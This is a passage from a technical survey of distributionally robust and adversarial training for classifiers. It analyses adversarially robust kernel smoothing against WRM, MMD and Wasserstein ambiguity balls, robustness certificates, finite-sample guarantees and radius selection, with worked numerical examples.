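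The same reversal occurs with logistic loss. For the earlier linear-model examples with margins −3 and 3, WRM's moves are proportional to the slopes of the loss, 0.95 and 0.047. For a small bandwidth, ARKS's moves are proportional to these slopes divided by the losses, 3.05 and 0.049. The ratios are 0.31 and 0.98, so ARKS moves the correctly classified example about three times as far as the misclassified one. The correctly classified example still contributes little to the objective because its loss remains small.

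WRM is a limiting case of ARKS. Add a constant $a$ to the loss and set $\sigma=a/\gamma$. On a bounded domain with a bounded cost,

$$\big(l(u)+a\big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\gamma\,c(u,x)}{a}\Big)=a+l(u)-\gamma\,c(u,x)+O(1/a).$$

The k-transform minus $a$ tends to the WRM surrogate $l_\gamma(x)$ as $a$ grows. Adding a constant to the loss therefore changes what ARKS learns, though it would make no difference to ordinary training or to WRM.

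### When the inner problem has a single peak

In WRM, a transport price above $M/2$ makes the inner problem strongly concave, where $M$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss gradient. For ARKS, the log-loss replaces the loss and $1/\sigma$ replaces γ. If the gradient of $\log l$ has Lipschitz constant $M_{\log}$, the condition becomes

$$\sigma<\frac{2}{M_{\log}} .$$

The second derivatives of the log-loss are

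$$\nabla^2\log l=\frac{\nabla^2 l}{l}-\frac{\nabla l\,\nabla l^\top}{l^2}.$$

The second term can only make the function more concave. The first term divides by the loss, so it could be large for examples that the model already fits well. If the loss never falls below $l_{\min}>0$, then $\sigma<2l_{\min}/M$ is enough to ensure concavity, but this may require a very small σ.

In the running example $l_{\min}$ is zero, and the inner problem at 0 has two peaks, at −1 and 1. Gradient ascent on $u^2e^{-u^2}$ cannot leave 0 because the gradient there is zero, even though 0 is the adversary's worst choice, so an implementation would need a random start. From the point 2, ascent on the logarithm with step size $\sigma/2$ reduces to $u\leftarrow2+1/u$. The iterates are 2.5, 2.4 and 2.417, approaching the maximiser at 2.414.

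Adding a constant $a$ to the loss removes the double peak if $\sigma<a$. The point 0 then stays where it is, as in WRM.

Cross-entropy behaves much better than the bound with $l_{\min}$ suggests. Write $z_j$ for the class scores and $y$ for the true class. The loss is

$$l=\log(1+e^t),\qquad t=\log\sum_{j\ne y}e^{z_j}-z_y .$$

As a function of $t$, the logarithm of this loss is increasing and concave, with slope between 0 and 1. Concavity reduces to the inequality $\log(1+e^t)\le e^t$. If the gradient of $t$ with respect to the input has Lipschitz constant $M_t$, the upward curvature of the logarithm of the loss in the input is therefore at most $M_t$. Any $\sigma<2/M_t$ then makes the inner problem strongly concave, however small the loss is.

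For a linear classifier with two classes, $t$ is linear in the input, so $M_t=0$ and every bandwidth works. For the same classifier on all of $\mathbb R^d$, WRM needs a transport penalty above $\|\beta\|^2/8$, where $\beta$ is the weight vector. For deep networks, $M_t$ is generally unknown. ReLU activations can also give $t$ a kink that no finite bandwidth removes, as in WRM.

### The certificate bounds the log-loss

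The robustness certificate in Zhu and colleagues' talk on ARKS is

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\log l(\theta,u)]\;\le\;\log\Big\{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N l^k(\theta,\xi_i)\Big\}+\frac{\rho}{\sigma}+e_N,$$

where $P_0$ is the true distribution and $e_N$ is a sampling term that tends to zero as the sample grows. The quantity in braces is the training objective, so the certificate costs nothing extra once training has computed the suprema.

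If the ball is centred on the data and the sampling term is dropped, the proof takes two steps. First, weak duality, applied to the log-loss with multiplier $1/\sigma$, bounds the worst case by $\rho/\sigma$ plus the average of $\log l^k(\xi_i)$. Second, because the logarithm is concave, this average is at most the logarithm of the average of $l^k(\xi_i)$.

In the running example with $\rho=0.25$, the certificate is $\log2.64+0.25\approx1.22$. Its exponential, about 3.39, is below the true worst-case expected loss over the order-2 ball, 3.66, so it does not bound the expected loss.

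A bound on $\mathbb E[\log l]$ bounds the geometric mean of the loss, $\exp(\mathbb E[\log l])$, which can be much lower than the ordinary mean. If nine images have a loss of 0.001 and a tenth has a loss of 5, the mean is 0.50 and the geometric mean is 0.002. The bound therefore does little to limit how many examples a model gets wrong, because very confident correct predictions can offset the errors.

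The running example is an extreme case. The distribution that attains 3.66 leaves half the mass at 0, where the loss is zero, so the geometric mean of the loss is zero. An adversary who maximises the expected log-loss within the same budget moves 0 to 0.68 and 2 to 2.21, which gives an expected log-loss of 0.40. The duality step alone gives a bound of 0.55. Most of the gap between 0.40 and 1.22 comes from the second step, which exchanges the average and the logarithm.

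One can recover a bound on the expected loss by training on $e^l$ instead of $l$. The logarithm then undoes the exponential, and the certificate on the sample becomes

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[l]\;\le\;\frac\rho\sigma+\log\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\exp\big(l_{1/\sigma}(\xi_i)\big),$$

where $l_{1/\sigma}$ is the WRM surrogate with $\gamma=1/\sigma$. The right side has the same form as the dual for an adversary who can both move and reweight examples. It is never below the WRM certificate at the same price. With $\sigma=0.2$ and $\rho=0.25$, the running example gives 5.56, compared with 3.75 for WRM with $\gamma=5$. Exponentiation also puts far more weight on high-loss examples, including any with wrong labels.

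### A bound on the pointwise adversary

The ARKS objective does bound the ordinary adversarial training loss, by a short argument that needs no duality. For any $u$, the definition of the supremum gives $l^k(x)\ge l(u)\exp(-c(u,x)/\sigma)$, and rearranging gives

$$l(u)\;\le\;l^k(x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{c(u,x)}{\sigma}\Big).$$

With squared distance as the cost, an adversary who can move each point by at most ε can raise the exponential factor to at most $e^{\varepsilon^2/\sigma}$. Averaging over the data,

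$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sup_{\|u-\xi_i\|\le\varepsilon}l(u)\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon^2/\sigma}\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N l^k(\xi_i).$$

For $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\sigma=1$, the right side is $e^{0.25}\times2.64\approx3.39$, the same number as before. It is a valid bound here because the pointwise adversarial loss is 3.25.

In this example, the bound is tighter than any WRM certificate at radius 0.5, which covers the whole order-2 ball and so cannot be lower than 3.66. ARKS covers fewer distributions, and its allowance is a multiple of each example's k-transform, so most of it goes to the point 2, where the loss can rise most. The same argument fails for an average budget because $\exp(c/\sigma)$ grows so quickly that a few examples that move a long way can raise its average far above $e^{\rho/\sigma}$.

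The inequality also gives each image its own certified radius. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least $\log2$. As long as $l^k(x)$ is below $\log2$, no perturbation shorter than

$$\sqrt{\sigma\log\frac{\log2}{l^k(x)}}$$

can therefore make the classifier wrong. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $l^k(x)=0.1$, this radius is about 0.98 in Euclidean distance. The result holds only if $l^k(x)$ is the true supremum or an upper bound on it. If gradient ascent stops at a lower local maximum, the computed radius is too large.

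### ARKS does not solve an MMD-ball problem

Adversarially robust kernel smoothing is less closely linked to the previous section than its name suggests. A poster by Zhu and colleagues describes the k-transform as a "constructive feasible solution to Kernel DRO", meaning that it lies above the loss everywhere, as the dual for an MMD ball requires. But that dual, which they derived in earlier work, also requires the majorant to be a constant plus a function in the RKHS, and it adds ε times that function's norm to the objective.

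The k-transform need not lie in the RKHS. In the running example it has a kink at 0, where its slope jumps from −0.74 to 0.74 as the adversary's best destination switches from −1 to 1. Every function in the RKHS of a Gaussian kernel is infinitely differentiable, so this k-transform isn't in the RKHS, even after adding a constant.

The ARKS objective also has no MMD radius or norm penalty. With $\sigma=2$, its kernel is the Gaussian kernel of width 1 from the previous section, and the objective is 3.22. The worst-case expected loss over the MMD ball of radius 0.5 for that kernel is 6.22. Minimising the ARKS objective therefore does not solve the MMD problem or bound its value. The ARKS certificate applies to Wasserstein balls, because the kernel contains the transport cost.

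### The kernel weight in the parameter update

ARKS trains much like WRM. For each training example ξ, it runs gradient ascent to find a point $u^*$ that maximises the product of loss and kernel, and then takes a gradient step on the model parameters. The cost per step is therefore similar. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the objective for this example is

$$k(u^*,\xi)\,\nabla_\theta l(\theta,u^*).$$

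WRM's parameter step has no factor like $k(u^*,\xi)$, because WRM subtracts its transport penalty, which does not depend on θ. An ARKS implementation that reused the WRM step would give too much influence to the examples that the adversary moves furthest, because they have the smallest kernel values. In the running example, the kernel value is 0.37 for the point 0 and 0.84 for the point 2, so omitting it more than doubles the influence of the point 0 relative to the point 2.

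This can change the result. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, with loss $(u-\theta)^2$ and data points 0, 0 and 2. Ordinary training and WRM both give $\theta=0.67$, the mean. With $\sigma=1$, minimising the ARKS objective gives about 0.57, while an update without the kernel factor settles at about 0.22. That update gives full influence to the two points at 0, which are close to θ and are moved a long way by the adversary.

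The unweighted update is still adversarial training, since it lowers the loss at perturbed inputs. However, the certificate uses the weighted objective, so training without the kernel factor doesn't directly minimise the certified quantity. Multiplying each example's gradient by its kernel value corrects this and adds almost no computation.

### The kernel distance envelope

One can also use the kernel to define a penalty and subtract it from the loss, as WRM does with its transport cost. If the penalty is the RKHS distance between the bumps at $u$ and $x$, the envelope for a Gaussian kernel is

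$$\sup_{u\in\mathcal X}\Big[l(u)-\gamma\sqrt{2-2k(u,x)}\Big].$$

On a bounded domain with a continuous loss, the envelope tends to the loss at $x$ as $\gamma\to\infty$. As $\gamma\to0$, the penalty disappears and it tends to the largest loss in the domain.

The penalty never exceeds $\sqrt2\,\gamma$, however far the adversary moves. The adversary can therefore gain by moving to any point where the loss is more than $\sqrt2\,\gamma$ higher than at $x$. On an unbounded domain, the envelope of a loss with no upper bound is infinite for every γ. The k-transform can remain finite in such cases. For example, the k-transform of $u^2$ on the whole line is finite for a Gaussian kernel of any bandwidth, because the kernel decays faster than the loss grows.

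The bounded penalty also makes the inner search harder. In the running example with a kernel width of 1, the adversary leaves the point 0 in place when $\gamma=6.5$ but moves it to either end of the interval when $\gamma=6.3$. Gradient ascent from 0 would not find that move, because the penalty rises faster than the loss near 0. Far from the data point, the penalty is almost flat and no longer pulls the search back towards it.

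This variant doesn't solve the MMD problem either. By the duality formula, its average corresponds to an order-1 Wasserstein ball with the kernel distance as the transport cost. The MMD is never larger than this Wasserstein distance, so the MMD ball of the same radius contains the Wasserstein ball. At radius 0.5 and width 1, the worst-case expected loss in the running example is 5.20 over the Wasserstein ball and 6.22 over the MMD ball.

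### Image experiments

Zhu and colleagues compared ARKS with ordinary training, WRM and adversarial training with projected gradient descent on three image data sets. The first was Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The second was CIFAR-10, for which they used a residual network. The third was CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task was to detect whether people were wearing glasses.

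The experiments included white-box attacks, which use the gradients of the network under test, and transferred attacks, whose perturbations were computed on a separate, ordinarily trained network. The attacks used projected gradient ascent or a single-step gradient method.

The results are curves of test error against perturbation size. One CelebA plot on the poster by Zhu and colleagues compares ARKS at two bandwidths with WRM at two transport penalties, under transferred attacks that limit the change to each pixel. According to the paper's summary, ARKS is competitive with the leading certifiable methods based on the Wasserstein distance.

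This evidence supports ARKS as a workable way to train deep networks, but leaves their robustness uncertain. Transferred attacks can greatly overstate robustness, because a perturbation that fools an ordinary network may not fool one trained differently. White-box attacks avoid this problem, but a simple gradient attack can still miss many perturbations that cause errors. AutoAttack would be a harder test, and the shared-budget experiments in an earlier section showed that a better search alone can lower measured accuracy by more than 20 points.

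The curves also compare the methods only at particular settings. A bandwidth of 0.5, a transport penalty of 1 and a per-pixel limit of 0.1 have no common unit, so one method can look more robust simply because its setting is stronger. Matching the methods on clean accuracy, or on how far their adversaries move the training images on average, would give a fairer comparison.

The certificates also do not cover the usual attacks on these networks. Changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a squared Euclidean distance of about 3.0. With this cost and the example CIFAR-10 setting of $\sigma=0.1$, the pointwise bound multiplies the k-transform by $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. A bandwidth of 3 would reduce the factor to about $e$, but it would also let the adversary move much further and make a single peak less likely. The example settings for CIFAR-10 and CelebA use ReLU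 and leaky ReLU activations, which have kinks, so the concavity guarantee does not apply to either network at any bandwidth. Any robustness that ARKS gives them against per-pixel attacks is therefore an empirical finding.

### Work on neighbouring problems

No direct successor to ARKS seems to have appeared, although other researchers have combined kernels and adversarial training in different ways. Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the adversary perturb an input's representation in the RKHS instead of the input itself. A model $f$ in the RKHS predicts $\langle f,k(x,\cdot)\rangle$, so adding a perturbation of norm at most δ to $k(x,\cdot)$ changes the prediction by at most $\delta\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$. For squared loss and a target $y$, the largest loss is exactly

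$$\big(|y-f(x)|+\delta\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\big)^2 .$$

This needs no gradient ascent and has no local maxima to avoid. Ribeiro and colleagues also report that the resulting estimator adapts to the noise level and to the smoothness of the target function. But the method applies to models in an RKHS, whereas ARKS uses the kernel only to weight perturbations and can train any differentiable network.

Perturbing representations can also be too cautious. For a Gaussian kernel of width $s$, moving an input by a distance $t$ moves its representation by at most $t/s$, so $\delta=t/s$ covers every such move. However, most vectors within $\delta$ of $k(x,\cdot)$ do not represent any input. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) similarly calls the bound in earlier feature-space methods "often over-conservative", and describes adversarial training of kernel classifiers as an open problem.

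Its own method approximates the effect of perturbing the inputs. For logistic loss, with each input coordinate perturbed by at most $\varepsilon$, the approximation is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the classifier's partial derivatives. The resulting problem has one minimisation and one maximisation, and becomes ordinary kernel logistic regression when $\varepsilon=0$. Like the gradient penalties for small Wasserstein balls, the approximation uses only the slopes at the training points, whereas ARKS can find a steep rise further away if its inner search reaches it.

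## How large the ball should be and what guarantees follow

A ball around the training data can allow for sampling error, the difference between the training sample and the population it came from. It can also allow for a change after training, such as an attack or a new scanner. These purposes call for different radii. Sampling error shrinks as the data set grows, so the radius can shrink with it, but an attacker who may change each pixel by 8/255 can do so however many training images there were.

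### Balls that contain the population

As the first section noted, the worst case over a ball that contains the true distribution $P_0$ bounds the expected loss under $P_0$:

$$\mathbb E_{P_0}[l(\theta,\xi)]\;\le\;\sup_{P:\,D(P,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_P[l(\theta,\xi)].$$

If the radius is large enough for the ball to contain $P_0$ in 95% of random samples, the bound holds with probability at least 95%. Staib and Jegelka state this for a fixed model. But whether the ball contains $P_0$ does not depend on the model, so the bound holds for all models at once, including the one that training selects using the same data, and the optimizer's curse does not invalidate it.

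The difficulty is that a Wasserstein ball in $d\ge3$ dimensions generally needs a radius of order $N^{-1/d}$. If the data are spread evenly over a unit cube, balls of radius $r$ around the $N$ sample points cover a volume proportional to $Nr^d$, so most of the cube is further than about $N^{-1/d}$ from every sample point. Any transport plan from the population to the sample therefore has to move most of the mass at least that far.

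For the MMD, the order is $N^{-1/2}$ in every dimension. With a Gaussian kernel, the mean embedding of the sample is an average of $N$ independent bumps of norm 1, and its mean squared distance from the population's embedding is

$$\mathbb E\,\|\mu_{\hat P}-\mu_{P_0}\|_{\mathcal H}^2=\frac{1-\|\mu_{P_0}\|_{\mathcal H}^2}{N}\le\frac1N .$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 pixel values each. Leaving out constants, the two rates are:

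| Distance | Rate | Value for CIFAR-10 | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | $N^{-1/d}$ | 0.996 | $2^{3072}$ times as much |
| MMD | $N^{-1/2}$ | 0.0045 | 4 times as much |

Real images do not fill the pixel cube, and the Wasserstein rate improves if the data lie close to a lower-dimensional set. With an effective dimension of 20, the value would be 0.58, which is still large.

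The two radii are not in the same units, and a small MMD radius doesn't guarantee a small worst-case loss. The MMD objective multiplies the radius by the RKHS norm of the majorant, which can be very large if the loss changes quickly from one image to the next. The worst case can therefore still depend on the dimension through this norm. The result is useful when the norm is not too large. For kernel ridge regression with a Gaussian kernel, Staib and Jegelka recover the standard bound on population loss up to a small constant.

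### An MMD radius for sampling error

Staib and Jegelka also give a radius with its constants. If $k(x,x)\le M$ for all $x$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P_0,\hat P)\;\le\;2\sqrt{\frac MN}+\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}N}.$$

With $M=1$, 95% confidence and 50,000 images, the radius is $0.0089+0.0109$, or about 0.02. With only two data points, as in the running example, it is 3.1. This is larger than $\sqrt2$, so the ball contains every distribution and the guarantee is the worst case over the domain, which is 9. Reducing the radius to 0.5 requires 80 data points.

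A radius set in this way does not account for deliberate perturbations, because the formula contains only the number of examples, the kernel's largest value and the confidence level. With a million images the radius would be 0.0044, even though the attacker would be as strong as before.

On CIFAR-10, the two requirements are far apart. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image by 1.74 in Euclidean distance. Moving all images by a distance $t$ changes the MMD by at most $t/s$, where $s$ is the kernel width, so this bound places the attack inside a ball of radius 0.02 only if $s$ is at least 87. Two images can be at most 55.4 apart, so a kernel of width 87 or more gives every pair a similarity of at least 0.82 and hardly distinguishes them.

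By the triangle inequality, the ball covers both the attack and sampling error if its radius is the sum of the allowances for each. With $s=20$, the radius is $0.087+0.020=0.107$, of which 0.087 is for the attack. An MMD ball of this size also lets the adversary replace about 7.5% of the images with arbitrary ones.

### Guarantees from smaller Wasserstein balls

Kuhn and colleagues point out in their 2019 tutorial that the bound on population loss holds if some distribution in the Wasserstein ball has an expected loss at least as high as that of $P_0$, even if the ball doesn't contain $P_0$ itself. The smallest radius that satisfies this condition often shrinks much faster than $N^{-1/d}$.

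Linear models are the easiest case. Suppose the loss depends on the input only through $\langle\beta,x\rangle$, and the inputs may lie anywhere in $\mathbb R^d$. Moving the sample points along β is then enough to give $\langle\beta,x\rangle$ its population distribution. This makes the expected loss equal to the population loss, even if the moved sample is very different from $P_0$ in other directions. The transport problem is one-dimensional, so the distance needed is typically of order $N^{-1/2}$. Covering all directions β at once requires a larger radius, but $d$ no longer appears in the exponent.

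For other models, a rough calculation with the gradient penalty for small order-2 balls shows what matters. Let σ be the standard deviation of the loss and $G$ its root mean squared gradient. In 95% of samples, the training average is at most about $1.645\,\sigma/\sqrt N$ below the population loss. The worst case over an order-2 ball is about $\varepsilon G$ above the training average. The worst case therefore exceeds the population loss if

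$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{1.645}{\sqrt N}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{G}.$$

For many distributions, a Poincaré inequality bounds $\sigma/G$ for all smooth losses. For the standard normal distribution, the bound is 1 in every dimension. With 50,000 examples, a radius of 0.0074 is then enough for one fixed model. A guarantee for the trained model has to hold for every model in the family it was chosen from, which requires a larger radius if the family is rich.

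Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derived a finite-sample guarantee from this trade-off between the average loss and its variation. Earlier guarantees for general losses either had the dimension-dependent rate or held only in the limit of large samples. Gao's analysis also covers training with Lipschitz and gradient penalties.

Some bounds add error terms to the robust objective, such as the sampling term in the certificate of the Wasserstein robust method. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removes such terms for general classes of models. With high probability, the robust objective alone is then an upper bound on the population loss, so training minimises the bound directly. The result can also cover a shift in distribution at test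 time, and it extends to objectives with added regularisation. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends the guarantees to arbitrary transport costs and to parametric losses that include deep networks with nonsmooth activations. These include ReLU networks, which the concavity conditions of earlier sections exclude. However, the guarantee concerns the exact worst case, which gradient ascent on a deep network may not find.

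### The adversarial loss on new data

The radius can also be set to cover only the attack, not sampling error. A separate term then accounts for the difference between the robust loss on the training data and the robust loss on the population.

Birrell and Shen answered it in March 2026 for the hard ε-limit of ordinary adversarial training and for soft limits, which let the adversary leave the ε-ball at a cost. Let the loss lie between 0 and $b$. Their proof shows that, with probability at least $1-\exp(-2Nt^2/b^2)$, every model in the family satisfies

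$$\sup_{W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[l]\;\le\;\sup_{W_c(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[l]+2D_N+t .$$

The term $D_N$ measures the richness of the family and is of order $N^{-1/2}$ for a bounded set of parameters. Training to within a small optimisation error therefore gives a model whose robust population loss is close to the lowest in the family. The input dimension affects the bound only through the constants.

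The main assumptions are:

- The inputs form a convex set, and the loss is Lipschitz in the input.
- The transport cost has an upper limit wherever it is finite. For a soft limit this normally means a bounded domain.
- The penalty for leaving the ε-ball eventually grows faster than linearly, as the square of the overshoot does.

Soft limits weaken the guarantee only slightly. If the penalty is the overshoot to the power $q$, minimising over the transport multiplier γ adds about as much complexity as $q$ extra parameters. Adding a linear term to the penalty reduces this to about one extra parameter, because the surrogate then stops changing once γ is large enough.

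The error terms also do not depend on the budget $\rho$. An earlier bound for order-$p$ Wasserstein balls had a term proportional to $\rho^{-(p-1)}$, which is a problem for adversarial training because the budget there is small and stays fixed as the data grow.

Birrell and Shen obtain an error of order $\sqrt{\log N/N}$ for an adversary who can also reweight the examples. This result applies only to classification and requires every class to have positive probability. The probability of failure includes the chance that the sample contains too few examples of some class. This matters because the adversary can put extra weight on the class with the highest loss, and that loss would be hard to detect in a sample with very few examples of the class.

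These results give rates, and their constants are large. For a hard limit, with $m$ parameters in a unit ball and a loss between 0 and 1 that has Lipschitz constant 1 in the parameters, the bound on $2D_N$ is $48\sqrt{2m/N}$. With 50,000 examples and ten parameters, this is 0.96, almost the entire range of the loss. With a million parameters and the same number of examples, it is about 300.

Kim and Kwon, in September 2026, studied the fluctuations of the risk instead of bounding them. They let the learner choose any measurable classifier that outputs class probabilities, and use the probability of a wrong prediction as the loss. The adversary pays a transport cost and cannot change labels. Write $R(P)$ for the lowest robust risk that any classifier can achieve when the data follow $P$. Their first central limit theorem is

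$$\sqrt N\,\big(R(\hat P)-\mathbb E\,R(\hat P)\big)\;\to\;\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where σ² is the variance over the data of a function that solves the dual problem, called the optimal potential.

The mean $\mathbb E\,R(\hat P)$ may differ from the population risk $R(P_0)$. Kim and Kwon add random noise to both the sample and the population to centre the result on the population. Their second theorem describes the difference between the two smoothed risks, again on the scale $1/\sqrt N$. It requires a smooth noise density and a data distribution whose tails are not too heavy.

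Both theorems assume that the optimal potential is unique. Kim and Kwon prove this for two classes whose distributions have densities and connected supports, except in a degenerate case where the potential is unique only up to constants. They also assume a transport cost that is continuous, strictly convex and grows faster than distance, such as $(\|u-x\|/\varepsilon)^p$ with $p>1$. The hard ε-limit violates this condition, so the theorems do not cover standard adversarial training.

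An example from the paper shows that, under a hard limit, an arbitrarily small error in locating the data can halve the risk. Three equally common classes sit at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the adversary can move each by at most 1, measured as the sum of the changes in the two coordinates. All three can reach (0, 0), where the classifier has to guess, so the lowest achievable error is 2/3. If the third class moves even slightly to the left, it can no longer meet the others. The adversary can then confuse only the first two classes, and the lowest achievable error falls to 1/3.

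Kim and Kwon also bound the excess risk, which is how much worse the classifier learned from the sample is than the best one for the population. For distributions with a finite third moment, the expected excess risk is at most of order $N^{-1/2}$ in one dimension, $\sqrt{\log N/N}$ in two and $N^{-1/d}$ in $d \geq 3$ dimensions. If the data have bounded support, a number just above their intrinsic dimension can replace $d$.

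The dependence on dimension returns because the learner may choose any classifier. Birrell and Shen avoid this dependence by restricting the learner to a fixed family of classifiers with finitely many parameters. Their result compares the trained model with the best model in that family, but even the best model may have a high robust loss.

### Sampling error and attacks in one objective

Adversarially trained models often have a much lower loss under attack on the training data than on new data, a problem known as robust overfitting. Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, treat it by giving the adversary two moves. The first shifts the whole distribution within an order-1 ball of radius $\varepsilon_1$, to allow for sampling error. The second perturbs each input by at most $\varepsilon_2$:

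$$\min_\beta\;\sup_{W_1(P,\hat P)\le\varepsilon_1}\mathbb E_P\Big[\sup_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon_2}l(\beta,x+z,y)\Big].$$

In the running example with $\varepsilon_1=\varepsilon_2=0.5$, the combined objective gives a worst-case expected loss of 5.5. The perturbation alone gives 3.25, and the order-1 shift alone gives 4.5. Putting both allowances into one order-1 ball of radius 1 gives 6. The combined objective is less pessimistic than this single ball because the perturbation allowance applies to each point separately, so the adversary cannot pool it across points.

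For logistic regression, the inner supremum has a closed form. The attacker lowers every margin by $\varepsilon_2\|\beta\|_*$, so the loss becomes

$$\log\!\big(1+\exp(-y\langle\beta,x\rangle+\varepsilon_2\|\beta\|_*)\big).$$

This loss is still convex in the input, with Lipschitz constant $\|\beta\|_*$, so if labels are fixed, the outer supremum only adds $\varepsilon_1\|\beta\|_*$ to its average. The radius $\varepsilon_2$ shifts the margins, and $\varepsilon_1$ penalises the weights. Selvi and colleagues also let the adversary change labels at a finite cost, and the problem remains convex.

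They then use auxiliary data, such as synthetic examples or data from a related source, to shrink the ambiguity set. They draw another order-1 ball around the auxiliary data and consider only distributions that lie in both balls. If both balls contain $P_0$, their intersection does too, so the guarantee still holds and the worst case is less pessimistic. The exact problem is NP-hard even with one training point and one auxiliary point. They instead solve a convex approximation whose value is never below the exact worst case, with two loss constraints for every pair of a training point and an auxiliary point.

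The second radius must be at least as large as the distance between the auxiliary distribution and $P_0$, and that distance is usually unknown. More auxiliary data cannot reduce the radius below this distance, so the method is most useful when training data are scarce.

The first experiment used ten small classification data sets from the UCI repository, with 15% of each for training and another 45% for fitting a generator of auxiliary examples. The attack changed each test input by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.05. Averaged over the ten data sets, the error rates under attack were 23.2% for ordinary logistic regression, 21.7% for adversarial training, 17.8% with the order-1 ball added and 16.3% with the intersection of two balls. Adversarial training on a mixture of real and auxiliary data had an error rate of 19.3%.

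The second experiment distinguished the digits 1 and 7, with 1,000 MNIST images for training and 1,000 auxiliary images of digits written by a different group of people. These are the mean error rates on test images over 25 runs, in per cent:

| Method | No attack | Euclidean limit 128/255 | Per-pixel limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.55 | 99.93 | 100.00 |
| Adversarial training | 1.55 | 3.36 | 2.60 |
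| Adversarial training with auxiliary data | 1.19 | 2.54 | 2.38 |
| Order-1 ball added | 0.64 | 2.40 | 2.20 |
| Intersection of two balls | 0.53 | 2.12 | 1.95 |

The attack on a linear model has a closed form, so these are true worst-case error rates, unlike the results of gradient attacks on networks. Adding the order-1 ball helped more than mixing in auxiliary data on all ten UCI data sets and in every MNIST setting, even though the UCI generator was trained on three times as many real examples as the training set contained. But the comparison did not include adversarial training with an ordinary penalty on the weights. The order-1 ball acts mainly through such a penalty, so a well-chosen one might have achieved much of the same gain.

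### Choosing the radius from the data

The published MMD bound holds for every distribution, so it is larger than necessary for most. Nemmour and colleagues estimate a smaller radius with the bootstrap, a method that treats the sample as if it were the population. They draw $N$ points from the sample with replacement, compute the MMD between this resample and the original sample, and repeat the procedure many times. They then set the radius to the 95th percentile of these MMD values.

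For 100 points from a standard normal distribution and 1,000 resamples, the paper reports a bootstrap radius of 0.013. A comparison with 10,000 additional points from the true distribution gave 0.010. The printed algorithm omits the square root, so these values are squared distances. The corresponding MMD radii are 0.114 and 0.100, and using 0.013 directly as the radius of an MMD ball would make it about nine times too small. The paper's bound, a slightly tighter version of the one above, gives 0.345, three times the bootstrap radius.

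In the portfolio test described earlier, the smaller radius also allowed higher returns. The bootstrap is justified only as the sample grows, so it gives no firm guarantee for a fixed $N$. Like the bound, it accounts for sampling error but not for attacks.

The same method would fail for Wasserstein balls in high dimensions. Suppose all images are about the same distance $D$ apart. A resample leaves out about 37% of the sample's points and repeats others, so its order-1 Wasserstein distance from the sample is about $0.37D$. But new images are also about $D$ away from every training image, so the population is about $D$ from the sample.

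Practitioners more often choose the radius by cross-validation, as Selvi and colleagues did in their experiments. They tried eleven values from 0 to 10 and kept those that gave the best results on held-out parts of the training data. But their guarantee assumes that the balls contain $P_0$, whereas cross-validation selects for good average performance and may choose a radius far too small for that. Their MNIST experiment used 1,000 images of 784 pixels, so the rate $N^{-1/d}$ is 0.99. They centred their grid around the rule of thumb $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.03, so the balls in the experiment may be very different from those in the theorem.

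If cross-validation selects a radius at least as large as the theorem requires, the guarantee still holds, because the ball contains $P_0$ with the stated probability even though the radius depends on the data. Gao and others showed that a much smaller ball can be enough, but cross-validation does not check whether the selected radius reaches even this lower threshold.

Guarantees that keep sampling error outside the ball place fewer restrictions on how its size is chosen. In Birrell and Shen's proof, the error terms do not depend on the budget $\rho$, and a single event covers all budgets. Their bound therefore remains valid if the modeller selects $\rho$ using the training data, though they do not state this. The same reasoning does not automatically apply to selecting the limit ε inside the transport cost. For a short list of candidate limits, the modeller can divide the allowed probability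 of failure among them. With 50,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, going from one candidate to ten raises the term $t$ from 0.0055 to 0.0073.

The attacker's limit has to come from knowledge of what an attacker can do, and Selvi and colleagues assume that this limit is known. It shouldn't come from cross-validation on clean data, which would tend to select a limit of zero because adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy.

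A fresh test set avoids the problem of data-dependent choices, including the choice of radius, because the model is fixed before testing. With 10,000 test examples, the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, with 95% confidence. The same bound holds for the error rate under attack if one can compute the worst perturbation of every test input, as in logistic regression. For a deep network, a gradient attack may miss some errors, and a larger test set does not correct for that.
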